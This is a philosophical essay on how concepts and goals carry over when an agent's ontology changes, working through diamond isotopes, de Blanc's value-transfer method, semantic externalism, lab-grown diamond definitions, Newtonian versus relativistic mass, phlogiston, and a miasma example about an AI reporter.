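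They could rebind "carbon" in a broad way, to every nucleus with six protons, or in a narrow way, to carbon-12 alone. Take a one-carat diamond, which weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10²² atoms. Under the broad definition, practically all of them count as diamond. Under the narrow one, an atom counts only if it and its four neighbors are all carbon-12. If the isotopes are scattered at random, the share that counts is

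0.989⁵ ≈ 0.95.

A maximizer with the narrow definition could therefore gain about 5% by taking existing diamonds apart and rebuilding them without carbon-13. A maximizer with the broad definition would gain nothing from this, but it would be willing to make diamonds from carbon-14, even though half of their atoms would decay into nitrogen in 5,700 years.

The choice of definition depends on why the programmers wanted diamond, and no further physics can settle it. For jewelry, the broad definition is fine. For drawing heat out of electronics, they might prefer something close to the narrow one, since diamond that is nearly free of carbon-13 conducts heat about 50% better at room temperature than ordinary diamond. Arbital calls choices like this value-laden and compares them to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of minds as made of parts, we can list the parts that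 chimpanzees have, but we still need to decide how much to care about them.

Arbital also suggests that the agent might rebind its goal to at least carbon-12, then pick out the edge cases and ask its programmers about them. This seems right. Discovering the nucleus is enrichment for carbon-12, because the same atoms count as before, but it is refinement for the other isotopes, where the programmers have a choice they did not know existed.

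### Carrying a goal across mechanically

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for transferring an agent's goal from an old ontology O₀ to a new one O₁ without asking anybody. Each ontology has a finite set of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes that action, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's goal is a function U that assigns a value to every old state.

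The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, which is the same direction as the translation map *c*, and a second map ψ that goes back. Both maps can give probabilities instead of a single state. The agent then values a new state by translating it with φ and applying U. De Blanc wanted each model to be able to stand in for the other, so the two maps should make the following total as small as possible:

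Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The first part is small if the agent can predict the result of an action in one model by translating into the other model, predicting there and translating back. The last two terms are small if both models predict the same sensor readings.

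De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best maps from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

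The method optimizes mutual prediction, and de Blanc required that its result not depend on how the states are labeled. For isotopes it would probably choose the broad definition, since carbon-12 and carbon-13 behave alike in nearly everything an agent might do with them, and the old model has no better match for carbon-13 than carbon. But it would choose that definition for both the jeweler and the electronics engineer, because their reasons for wanting diamond enter the formula only through U, which assigns values to old states and can't distinguish isotopes. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, but even a fast version would leave what people value out of a decision that depends on it.

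### What the samples settle

All of this assumes that "diamond" gets its meaning from a definition, which somebody must revise when the physics changes. Saul Kripke, in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), argued that words for natural substances don't get their meaning that way. This view, a form of semantic externalism, holds that what a word refers to depends partly on the speakers' surroundings, so their knowledge may not be enough to determine it.

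Putnam's best-known argument concerns water.

1. In 1750 nobody knew that water is H₂O. People recognized it by its look and taste, and learned the word from samples in rivers, wells and rain.
2. They did not use "water" for just anything that looked and tasted like this. They meant the liquid in those samples, whatever it was, and they could be wrong about whether something else was the same liquid.
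3. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that another compound, XYZ, fills its lakes and falls as rain. XYZ looks and tastes like water. A speaker there in 1750 could have had all the same thoughts and experiences as a speaker here.
4. The two speakers' words still had different extensions. Ours applied to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids in their samples.
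5. So when chemists learned that water is H₂O, they did not give the word a new meaning. They found out what it had applied to all along.

The same argument applies to diamond. People traded diamonds for centuries while knowing them only as very hard, brilliant stones. In 1797 Smithson Tennant burned diamond and found that it gave off as much gas as the same weight of charcoal, so it had to be carbon. In 1913 William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence used X-rays to show that each carbon atom in the crystal has four others around it. If Kripke and Putnam are right, "diamond" already referred to the carbon crystal in 1600, so a merchant who sold a colorless sapphire as a diamond that year said something false, even if nobody in his city could have told the difference.

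This is a strong reply to the case against the informed judge. On this view, learning the nature of diamonds does not give the judge a new question. Her description of a diamond has changed completely, but the asker was never relying on a description. The asker meant the stuff in the samples, which the judge now knows more about than the asker does. The reply also explains why we can say that people in 1600 were mistaken about some stones, which would make no sense if they had been using a different concept.

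The externalist reply works only for a judge who still goes by the samples. If her training gives her a definition that she would apply even where the samples contradict it, the samples no longer determine what her word refers to. The reply also doesn't support a judge who says the diamond is still on the pedestal after a thief has replaced it with a perfect copy. The owner's phrase "my diamond" refers to one particular stone, through her history with it. Kripke argued that a table made from a different block of wood would be a different table, however alike the two were, and by the same reasoning the copy is a different stone. On the externalist view, then, the owner's question keeps its meaning and this judge gets the answer wrong.

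The phrase "the same stuff" also leaves a gap in the argument, because a sample belongs to many kinds at once. If being carbon, as Tennant found diamond to be, were enough to make something diamond, charcoal and pencil lead would be diamond too. Every diamond anyone had handled by 1900 was carbon, had a particular crystal structure, was mostly carbon-12 and had come out of the ground. Pointing at such a stone and saying "that, and whatever is like it" doesn't determine which of these properties matters. Something about the speakers must determine that, such as their interests or what they would go on to say, and it may not have been definite enough to cover cases they had never imagined.

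### Discovery or decision

Joseph LaPorte developed this point in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). He accepts that samples help to fix what our words refer to, but argues that earlier use was often vague about cases that science later raised. He thinks that when scientists ruled on those cases, they made the word more precise rather than discovering that it was already precise.

The molecules of heavy water, for example, contain deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. Heavy water freezes at 3.8 °C, and mice that drink nothing else die. We can call it a kind of water, because it is H₂O with a heavier hydrogen, or a different liquid that resembles water. Both descriptions fit the samples from 1750, and nobody in 1750 had a view on which was right.

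LaPorte also examines the history of jade. Chinese craftsmen had carved one mineral, nephrite, for thousands of years before another, jadeite, arrived in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. They could see that it was different, yet jadeite came to count as jade. If the nature of the original samples had determined what jade was, jadeite would have been false jade, however widely people accepted it. It seems more accurate to say that the old use of the word did not determine whether jadeite was jade. Some philosophers hold that a word can refer partly to each of two things, and have applied this view to Newton's "mass". Their view and LaPorte's both reject the assumption that there was always one exact extension to discover.

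Chemists' treatment of isotopes gives both sides some support. Kasimir Fajans thought that isotopes were different elements, while Friedrich Paneth wanted to count them as one because ordinary chemical methods could not separate them. They disagreed about how to use the word "element" even though they agreed about the experiments, as we would expect if the word's meaning had been open. In 1923 an international committee adopted the number of protons as the test. That number explains nearly everything that chemists had used element names to keep track of, so an externalist can say that the committee recognized what those names had referred to all along. The case for discovery is strong for carbon, whose isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, but weaker for hydrogen, whose isotopes differ more.

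Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) made a similar case with a story about isolated islanders who have the word "bird" but have never seen an aircraft. In one version, they first see an airplane in flight, call it a bird, and go on to use the word for flying things, whether feathered or metal. In the other, they first find a crashed airplane in the jungle, take it for a strange sort of house, and would never call it a bird. In both versions, they believe they are using "bird" as their ancestors did. Wilson concluded that the order of events determined whether the word covered airplanes, and that nothing in the islanders' earlier use did.

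The story is more troubling for the informed judge than LaPorte's examples because Wilson's islanders never notice that they have made a choice. A committee that votes on a definition knows it has made one, and a judge who knew this could tell the asker. But if the judge is like the islanders, the order of her lessons, as well as her values, could determine what she calls a diamond, and she would sincerely report that this was the old meaning. Still, the harm is limited to cases that earlier use left open, so neither version of the islanders starts denying that sparrows are birds.

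### Stones from a laboratory

Laboratory-grown diamonds test these views on the word "diamond", whose samples everyone understands. The stones are carbon with the same crystal structure as mined diamonds, but they are made by a machine.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had defined "diamond" for jewelers since 1956. *Lab Grown Diamonds Are Diamonds, Says FTC*, from the trade publisher Rapaport, quotes the old definition as beginning "A diamond is a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon". The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), which took effect on August 16, 2018, deleted "natural". The guides now define a diamond as "a mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system", with a hardness of 10, a specific gravity of about 3.52 and a refractive index of 2.42.

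The FTC removed the word because laboratory-created products with "essentially the same optical, physical, and chemical properties as mined diamonds are also diamonds", which sounds like a discovery about what diamonds are. But the same sentence opens with "Based on changes in the market", which sounds like a decision, so both Putnam and LaPorte could cite it. In a passage that Rapaport also quoted, the FTC explained that mined stones were the only diamond products on sale in 1956. General Electric had announced laboratory-made diamonds a year earlier, but only as small grit for industry, so a definition for jewelers did not need to cover them.

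Other parts of the same Guides make it hard to believe that the FTC simply based its definition of a diamond on the nature of the samples. The Guides define a pearl by its origin, as something that forms inside a mollusk through an irritation or abnormality that humans have not "caused or induced". If someone plants the nucleus and the mollusk coats it with nacre, the result is a cultured pearl, and the seller must make clear that it "is not a pearl". Similarly, sellers may use the unqualified words "ruby", "sapphire" and "emerald" only for mined stones, although laboratories can make rubies with the same composition. The Guides therefore define diamonds by structure but pearls and rubies by origin, and it is hard to see what difference in the samples would require this.

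Trade bodies elsewhere had the same facts but chose the opposite definition. CIBJO (2015), the World Jewellery Confederation, welcomed an international standard, ISO 18323, that defines a diamond as "created by nature" and specifies that the word alone always implies a natural stone. India's standard IS 19469:2025 reserves "diamond" for mined stones, according to the Hindustan Times in *India defines a 'diamond' amid lab-grown surge, US tariff woes*. JCK's *Russia Requires Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"* (2026) lists Russia, Belgium and France as countries that require the term "synthetic". CIBJO endorsed that term too on September 7, 2026, as IDEX Online reported in *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns*. This reversed CIBJO's 2010 acceptance of "laboratory-grown diamond".

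This looks like good evidence for LaPorte, but we should discount some of it because the mined-diamond trade has money at stake and may dispute a word that is perfectly clear. Historical evidence also supports the externalists. In 1893 the chemist Henri Moissan claimed to have made tiny diamonds in an electric furnace. Other chemists doubted that his crystals were diamond, but they did not argue that a crystal from a furnace couldn't be one. A year later H. G. Wells published "The Diamond Maker", a story about a man who says he has done the same, and readers needed no new concept to follow it. People were ready to call a man-made stone a diamond about sixty years before anyone could reliably produce one.

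The old use of "diamond" probably left less open about laboratory-grown stones than the later dispute suggests. As the name of a material, the word already covered them, and Kripke and Putnam are close to right. But when people used it for something to buy, they also made an assumption about the stone's origin, and nobody had needed to ask whether that assumption was part of the word's meaning.

### The buyer's question and the chemist's

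A chemist who asks whether a stone is a diamond wants to know what it is made of and how its atoms are arranged. A buyer who asks a jeweler the same thing may want to know whether the stone came out of the ground, because she cares about its rarity or expects it to keep its price. The answer to both questions is "yes" for a mined diamond and "no" for glass. For a laboratory-grown stone, the chemist's answer is "yes" and this buyer's answer is "no". Another buyer may want only a hard, bright stone for a ring, in which case her answer is also "yes".

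Martin Rapaport, who founded the trade publisher, objected to the 2018 definition on behalf of the first buyer. Jeweller Magazine's *Diamond definition amended to include synthetics* quoted his complaint that the changes "focus on physical properties instead of scarcity and value differentiation". He thought the FTC had answered the chemist's question in a document meant to protect buyers, though he did not dispute the chemistry.

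The FTC also protected the buyer's question, but through rules outside the definition. The FTC explains that its industry guides are not laws but interpretations of the legal ban on deceptive practices, so a claim is judged by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. The Guides require a seller who uses the name of a precious stone for a laboratory-created one to put "laboratory-grown" or similar words directly before the name. They also forbid calling anything artificial "real", "genuine" or "natural". A jeweler therefore may not advertise a laboratory-grown stone as a "real diamond", even though it is a diamond by the FTC's definition. FTC staff have sent warning letters to sellers whose advertising did not follow these rules.

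The FTC publicly and deliberately refined the meaning of "diamond". It defined the word by composition and crystal structure, and required sellers to disclose when a stone was laboratory-grown. A buyer who asks whether a stone is a diamond can now learn both what it is made of and whether it was mined or grown, and work out which she cares about.

The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which grades diamonds for the trade, also separated the two kinds of stone, by changing how it graded them while still calling both diamonds. It created its color and clarity scales for mined diamonds in the 1940s. In 2019 it replaced its "Synthetic Diamond" report with a "Laboratory-Grown Diamond" report to match the FTC's revision, and kept the standard scales on it for reference (GIA, 2019). On June 2, 2025, GIA's *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025) announced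 that laboratory-grown stones would no longer get those grades. More than 95% of them fell within a very narrow range of color and clarity, so a scale designed for the wide variation among mined stones was no longer relevant to them.

GIA's *Quality assessment for D-to-Z laboratory-grown diamonds* (2025) gives the rules for the new service, which began on October 1, 2025. A stone is "Premium" if it has the top color grade, D, a clarity of "Very, Very Slightly included" or better, and excellent polish and symmetry. A round brilliant also needs an excellent cut. Other stones are "Standard" if they meet a lower set of minimums, which allow colors from E to J and a clarity of "Very Slightly included". A stone that misses these minimums gets no assessment. GIA also laser-engraves "Laboratory-Grown" on the edge of each stone.

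The two new categories are thus built from the old grades. Before GIA calls a stone "Premium", a grader must still judge whether its color is D by the standard for mined stones. The graders have learned a new scheme and can still use the old one, which is what a defender of the informed judge hopes the judge could do. But a buyer who wants to know whether her laboratory-grown stone is an E or a J can no longer find out from the assessment, which reports "Standard" for both. Nobody's concept of color has changed; she has lost the answer because GIA decided that her question was not worth answering.

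GIA's case is encouraging about what experts can remember, and the FTC's about what they can communicate, but both depend on advantages that a judge of an AI's ontology may not have. The old and new standards for diamonds can be stated in a few ordinary words that buyers already understand, such as "mined" and "laboratory-grown". The experts also knew which difference buyers cared about. Laboratory-grown and mined stones differ in many ways, including their crystal growth patterns and impurities, but the FTC singled out origin for disclosure, rather than a property like carbon-13 content, because buyers might feel cheated if they weren't told a stone's origin.

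Someone who had mastered an alien ontology might know thousands of distinctions that people using the word "diamond" had never needed to make. She could not report them all, and she could not work out from the nature of the original samples which ones to mention. She would have to know what the asker wanted the diamond for. It is even less clear that a word such as "harm" has samples whose hidden nature could fix its reference, and the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment is meant to show that it does not.

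## Newton's mass and Priestley's phlogiston

A jeweler can teach someone the word "diamond" by pointing at one, but nobody can teach "mass" that way, because pointing at a cannonball leaves open whether the word means the ball's weight, size or hardness. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, makes the same point about temperature, which a person can't teach by pointing at a hot oven unless they also explain what a thermometer measures. People learn such words together with a theory, and if the theory is wrong, a question that uses its terms may be flawed too.

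A physicist trained in relativity has mastered a better ontology than Newton's, so she is a real example of an informed judge. We can check what she would say to someone who still thinks as Newton did. Modern chemists have a similar advantage over Joseph Priestley, the English chemist who explained burning with phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

### Kuhn on "mass"

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral language in which to state both and compare them point by point. "Mass" was one of his main examples. Textbooks derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only speeds far below that of light. Kuhn thought this derivation was spurious because the resulting formulas look like Newton's but still use Einstein's concept of mass. Einstein's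 mass can turn into energy, while the total of Newton's mass never changes. Physicists can measure both in the same way at low speeds, yet Kuhn insisted that "even then they must not be conceived to be the same".

If Kuhn was right, the objection to the informed judge applies very widely. A physicist who agrees that the Earth is more massive than the Moon would be answering a successor question, even though a Newtonian would have said the same words.

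Norton thinks this sort of argument assumes that the things a word might refer to are packed so closely together that any change in the theory moves the word from one to the next. Often they are far apart. Suppose a bag holds coins of about 5 grams each, and the coins weigh 51 grams in total. We conclude that there are ten coins and blame the extra gram on error, because there can't be 10.2 coins. Norton argues that, in the same way, a word can keep its referent even when people have false beliefs about what it refers to, if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Newton's and Einstein's theories give the Moon masses that differ by a scarcely measurable amount, so both are about the Moon's actual mass.

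This is convincing for another of Kuhn's examples. He held that people who called Copernicus mad for saying the Earth moves used "earth" to mean something that doesn't move, so Copernicus had to change the word's meaning. Norton replies that the word can refer only to the thing we stand on, whatever anyone believes about its motion. But "mass" is a harder case, because relativity has two quantities close to what Newton had in mind.

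### Two quantities where Newton had one

A body's proper mass, or rest mass, is the mass that someone moving along with it would measure. Its relativistic mass is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, *c*, and this depends on how fast the body is moving relative to whoever is measuring. To get the relativistic mass, we multiply the proper mass by the Lorentz factor,

γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

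where *v* is the body's speed. For a body with a proper mass of 2 kg that passes us at 0.6 of the speed of light, √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so γ = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the relativistic mass is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 kg.

Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass does not depend on its speed. No single quantity has both properties. Suppose a body with a proper mass of 2 kilograms moves at 0.6 times the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is 2.5 kilograms, which gives the correct momentum of 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, in units of kilograms times the speed of light, but relativistic mass changes with speed. Proper mass is constant, but it gives a momentum of only 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

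Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) to argue that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton meant. Nothing in Newton's experience could have made him choose between them. The comet of 1680, one of the fastest bodies he studied, passed the Sun at about 530 kilometers per second, and even at that speed the two masses differ by less than two parts in a million. Saying that his word "mass" referred to nothing would also be wrong, because then we could not count his many correct statements about planetary masses as true.

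Field proposed that Newton's "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and proper mass. To evaluate a sentence of Newton's, we read "mass" first as one quantity and then as the other. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings disagree.

"Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass does not depend on speed" are then neither true nor false. But the claim that one quantity has both properties is false on either reading. This seems to identify Newton's mistake correctly, since he thought a single quantity had both.

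The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Field's view is less sweeping than Putnam's argument that reference is indeterminate for any theory. Putnam's argument relies on far-fetched interpretations, like the dictionary that swapped diamonds for eggs. Field considered two quantities that physicists use, and he could say exactly where they differ.

### When the refinements agree

In the terms used so far, relativity refined the concept of mass. Field's rule for sentences suggests a rule for questions: a question survives the refinement of a concept if every refinement gives it the same answer. Let *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ be the versions of question *q* that we get by putting each refinement in place of the old concept. If the world is in state *s*, the question survives when

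A(*q*₁, *s*) = A(*q*₂, *s*) = … = A(*q*ₙ, *s*).

A physicist can answer "yes" to the Newtonian's question "Is the Earth more massive than the Moon?" without asking what he means by "massive". The Earth's proper mass is about 81 times the Moon's. The Moon moves around the Earth at about one kilometer per second, which adds only six parts in a trillion to its relativistic mass as measured from the Earth. Someone flying past both at nearly the speed of light would find much larger relativistic masses, but the two would grow by almost the same factor, so the Earth's would still be far larger.

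"Does mass change with speed?" does not survive as a single question in relativity, where "mass" could mean either of two quantities. For the body in the example, relativistic mass rises from 2 kg at rest to 2.5 kg, while proper mass stays at 2 kg. If the physicist gives only one of these answers, she has chosen a question on the Newtonian's behalf. She can explain the choice in words he already knows by saying that a moving body is harder to speed up further than his theory predicts, but that a scale travelling with the body will always show the same reading. He would probably ask which of these facts his question was about, and that response is a sign of refinement.

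The rule also works when a concept splits into more than two. For Newton, any two events either happened at the same time or did not. In relativity, the answer can depend on the observer's motion, so "at the same time" has as many refinements as there are states of motion. Michael Friedman compared the two theories' talk of time by asking what their words refer to instead of what role each word plays in its theory, as Field's rule also requires. Suppose a flare erupts on the Sun and, by our clocks, a bell rings in London ten minutes later. Light takes only about eight minutes to reach us, so all observers agree that the flare came first. If the bell rings after three minutes, some observers moving at more than about 0.36 of the speed of light will find that the bell came first. "Which came first?" therefore keeps its answer for the ten-minute bell but not for the three-minute one. On Earth,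 light crosses any room or city so quickly that almost every such question keeps its answer.

Such cases suggest that an imprecise concept usually does little harm. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, draws a similar conclusion about scientific terms in general. He argues that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms, but that this normally doesn't matter because it is still clear what the terms refer to.

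The rule depends on somebody drawing up a list of refinements. If we admit every quantity that resembles Newton's mass, hardly any question will have the same answer under all of them. If we admit only the ones that a physicist finds useful, what the old question could have meant may depend on the judge's new interests. It is reasonable to require that each refinement fit the clear cases in which the asker already used the word, but an AI's ontology might supply thousands of refinements, too many for a person to check.

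The rule also works only if the old concept left the choice open. If Newton meant one of the two quantities all along, his question about speed has a correct answer, and a physicist who replies "It depends what you mean" has failed to give it.

### Did Newton mean proper mass?

John Earman and Arthur Fine took this view in "Against Indeterminacy" (1977), a reply to Field. They argued that Newton's "mass" had a definite referent, proper mass.

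Relativity in its four-dimensional form supports them. A clock carried by the body in our example advances only 0.8 seconds for each second on ours. The body covers 0.6 light-seconds per second of our time, but 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 light-seconds per second of its own time. If "velocity" means distance per unit of the body's own time, then proper mass times velocity is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, the correct momentum. So proper mass has both properties that Newton ascribed to mass, and Field's reason for thinking the two candidates are evenly matched no longer holds.

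Newton also defined mass as the quantity of matter in a body, and he would hardly have thought that a body gains matter when an observer moves past it. Feyerabend, who defended incommensurability alongside Kuhn, drew the same contrast. He held that mass in classical physics is a property of the body itself, while mass in relativity is a relation between the body and a frame of reference. But proper mass, which is also part of relativity, is a property of the body itself.

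But the four-dimensional argument gets its result by choosing a meaning for "velocity". Newton thought that time was the same for everyone, so he had no reason to distinguish distance per unit of our time from distance per unit of the body's time. His "velocity" seems just as indeterminate as Field took his "mass" to be. There are then two good ways to translate his law of momentum:

| "Mass" | "Velocity" | Product |
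|---|---|---|
| relativistic mass, 2.5 | by our clock, 0.6 | 1.5 |
| proper mass, 2 | by the body's clock, 0.75 | 1.5 |

The other two combinations give 1.2 and 1.875, and both are wrong. This improves on Field's account by showing that we may have to refine a theory's words together instead of one at a time, but it doesn't show that Newton meant the second row.

Proper mass also fits some of Newton's other beliefs badly. He assumed that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Suppose two bodies, each with a proper mass of 2 kg, fly toward each other, each at 0.6 of the speed of light, then collide and stick together. The resulting lump is at rest, but it keeps the energy of the motion as heat, so its proper mass is 5 kg, while the proper masses of the original bodies add up to only 4 kg. Their relativistic masses before the collision add up to 5 kg, so relativistic mass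 fits Newton's assumption better. The extra kilogram also makes it hard to equate proper mass with a quantity of matter, since no matter was added.

Earman and Fine are probably right that proper mass is the best single translation, and most physicists today use "mass" for it. But many textbooks of the early twentieth century taught that mass increases with speed, and in 1989 the physicist Lev Okun was still urging his colleagues to drop "relativistic mass". A judge who learned physics from one of the older books would tell the Newtonian that mass changes with speed, and a judge who learned it from a recent one would tell him that it doesn't, though the two would agree about every experiment. If each took her own usage for what Newton had meant, at least one of them would be answering a successor question without noticing, much as Wilson's islanders did with "bird". Both would still give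 the right answer about the Earth and the Moon, whether Field or his critics are right.

Kuhn's own work gives some reason to think that a careful judge could notice a change in meaning. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* he describes repeatedly finding passages in old scientific texts, including Newton's, that made no sense. He writes that readers usually ignored such passages or attributed them to error or ignorance. Kuhn took them as a sign that the words had once meant something else, and he thought a historian could learn the older usage. He also advised scientists who fail to understand each other to recognize that they belong to different language communities and "become translators". So even the best-known defender of incommensurability did not believe that learning a new theory prevents people from understanding the old one.

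### Priestley's dephlogisticated air

Newton's "mass" at least had two real quantities close to it. Other concepts come from theories so mistaken that it is unclear whether anything fits them. If a word refers only when the theory around it is true, very few old words referred to anything. In a 1978 passage quoted in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey 2010), Putnam points out that if no scientific term of more than fifty years ago referred, then probably none of today's terms do either. A judge with a much better ontology than ours would then have to say "There is no such thing" whatever we asked her, and a theory of reference should not have this result.

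Phlogiston was the substance that things supposedly give off when they burn. According to the theory, charcoal is rich in phlogiston because it burns almost completely away, and a candle under a glass goes out when the air around it can absorb no more. Metals were thought to contain phlogiston too, and to lose it in a fire, leaving a powder called the calx, which turns back into metal when heated with charcoal. In 1774 Priestley used a large lens to heat the red calx of mercury and collected the gas that came off. A candle burned in it with an unusually bright flame. The following year he shut a mouse in a vessel of the gas. He expected a mouse to last about a quarter of an hour in the same amount of ordinary air, but this one lasted half an hour and then recovered. He concluded that the gas was air with its phlogiston removed, which could therefore absorb much more, and named it "dephlogisticated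 air". Antoine Lavoisier later called it oxygen and explained that things take it up from the air when they burn.

It is hard to say what Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to. If it referred to oxygen, we have to explain how a phrase that means "air without phlogiston" can refer to a gas that doesn't fit that description. If it referred to nothing, Priestley made no true statement about the gas in which his mouse survived, even though he had collected the gas and put the mouse in it himself.

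Philip Kitcher's solution, in "Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change" (1978), was to give up the assumption that a word always refers in the same way. Sometimes Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to talk about the gas in his vessel, and then the phrase referred to oxygen, because that was the gas he had. At other times he relied on his theory and meant whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, in which case the phrase referred to nothing.

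This lets a modern chemist tell Priestley that he was right about the mouse and the candle, and that dephlogisticated air does make up about a fifth of the atmosphere. She can add that he was wrong to think the gas had lost phlogiston, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Priestley could talk about the gas without knowing its nature, just as a merchant can talk about diamonds without knowing theirs, as semantic externalists would expect.

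The two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Priestley didn't distinguish them, and he might have used the phrase in both ways in one sentence, for example to say that a candle burns well in dephlogisticated air because the air has room for more phlogiston. We could say that the name refers to oxygen here and the explanation is false. But when he wondered whether dephlogisticated air would make a good medicine, he may have been thinking about the gas he had breathed or about a way to draw phlogiston out of the lungs. If he meant both, nothing determines which use it was. It seems best to treat Kitcher's two uses like Field's two masses, and have the chemist answer on each reading and say which is which.

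She also has to choose a theory of reference before she can say which of Priestley's words referred, and that choice may not be neutral. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that different chemical theories may demand incompatible theories of reference. An account based on samples suits "oxygen", since chemists can keep oxygen in a jar, but it helps less with "phlogiston", for which Priestley seldom had a sample. He thought he had one in the early 1780s, when he heated lead calx in inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, and found that the gas disappeared as the calx turned into lead. He concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston, so by Kitcher's method some of his later uses of "phlogiston" referred to hydrogen.

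There are more general reasons to hesitate before saying that phlogiston theorists were talking about nothing. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's share much of their structure. For example, both group burning with the rusting of metals and treat the recovery of a metal from its calx as the reverse process. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) holds that the older theory described the causal structure of the world correctly to some extent and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring. Phlogiston theorists thought that a metal loses something when it burns, and a chemist today would say that it does, because it gives up electrons.

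Whether chemists keep a word may therefore be partly a choice. They kept "atom", which had meant something indivisible, even after they learned to split atoms. They might also have kept "phlogiston" for whatever a metal loses in burning, and a modern judge would then agree with Priestley that charcoal is full of phlogiston.

### Was there miasma at the party?

Christiano and colleagues' miasma example raises the same problem for an AI. If ten guests catch influenza at a party whose hosts believe in miasma, the researchers would want the reporter to answer that miasma was present. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the researchers would want it to answer that miasma was absent, because the poisoning matches the usual pattern only "by coincidence".

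This applies Kitcher's method to one of the ways "miasma" can refer. It treats the word as a name for whatever caused the outbreaks from which people learned it, as "dephlogisticated air" could be a name for whatever was in the vessel. But people also had a theory of miasma, so the hosts might mean a vapor from rotting matter, and there was no such vapor in the room that could give anyone influenza.

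To see how much depends on this, we can add a case in which someone deliberately sprays the guests with influenza virus.

| What the hosts ask | Ordinary influenza | Poison | Virus released on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the usual cause of such outbreaks present? | yes | no | yes |
| Was there a disease-causing vapor from rotting matter? | no | no | no |
| Can the sick guests pass the illness on to their families? | yes | no | yes |
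| Did someone make the guests ill deliberately? | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows are both ways of asking whether there was miasma. Both answer "no" for the poison, so by the rule for refinements the question survives there, but they disagree about ordinary influenza. The hosts would need to know which reading the reporter had used, because they will act on their other beliefs about miasma. If the reporter says miasma was present, the hosts may conclude that the house is dangerous and send the sick guests home to their families, which would spread the virus. The answer matches the pattern Christiano and colleagues wanted, but it could do more harm than no answer.

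A reporter that always uses the vapor reading would never mislead the hosts about the house. But it would give the same answer in all three cases, so they could not learn from it whether they had been at the scene of a crime. They could not reliably learn this under the first reading either, since the answer would be "yes" for both ordinary influenza and the deliberate release.

The last two questions are much better because they don't mention miasma, and the hosts and a virologist would agree on what counts as an answer. They also cover most of what the hosts would want to know. This fits Christiano and colleagues' advice to ask why things look as they do. The important question is whether the party looks like an ordinary outbreak because it was one or because somebody arranged it, and the hosts can understand the difference without giving up their belief in miasma.

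### Is "There is no such thing" an answer?

Philosophers have long disagreed about sentences whose subject doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false, because its meaning includes the claim that France has a king. Strawson replied that someone who says it today has said nothing true or false, so the question of whether it is true doesn't arise. On Russell's view, replying "There is no such thing" would settle whether the sentence is true, while on Strawson's it would reject the question, though perhaps helpfully.

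Whether the chemist answers Priestley seems to depend on his question. If he asks whether phlogiston exists, her "no" is an answer, and he would have given the same one if he had come to accept her evidence. If he asks how much phlogiston an ounce of charcoal contains, he has assumed that it contains some. "None" is literally an answer, but the chemist is really telling him to stop asking. If he asks why phlogiston leaves a metal in the fire, she can't give him a reason, and saying "There is no such thing" rejects the question.

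Even a correct "no" can mislead. Suppose a candle has gone out in a closed jar, and Priestley asks whether the air in the jar is full of phlogiston. A chemist says "no", since phlogiston doesn't exist. In Priestley's theory, air with little phlogiston is the best to breathe, so he would expect a mouse to do well in the jar, but it would suffocate. He would have been better off with the false answer "yes". To answer safely, the chemist has to say that no air contains phlogiston, and that this air will not support a flame or a mouse. The second part is what Priestley wanted to know, and he already has the concepts to understand it.

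A chemist who says that phlogiston doesn't exist must be using Priestley's concept, and this is the important point for the objection to the informed judge. She knows what Priestley thought phlogiston was, and she denies that anything fits. If she had replaced his concept with another under the same name, her denial would not contradict him. Chemists did replace phlogiston as a way of explaining fire, but the discovery that it doesn't exist was enrichment, because they kept the same concept and learned that nothing fits it.

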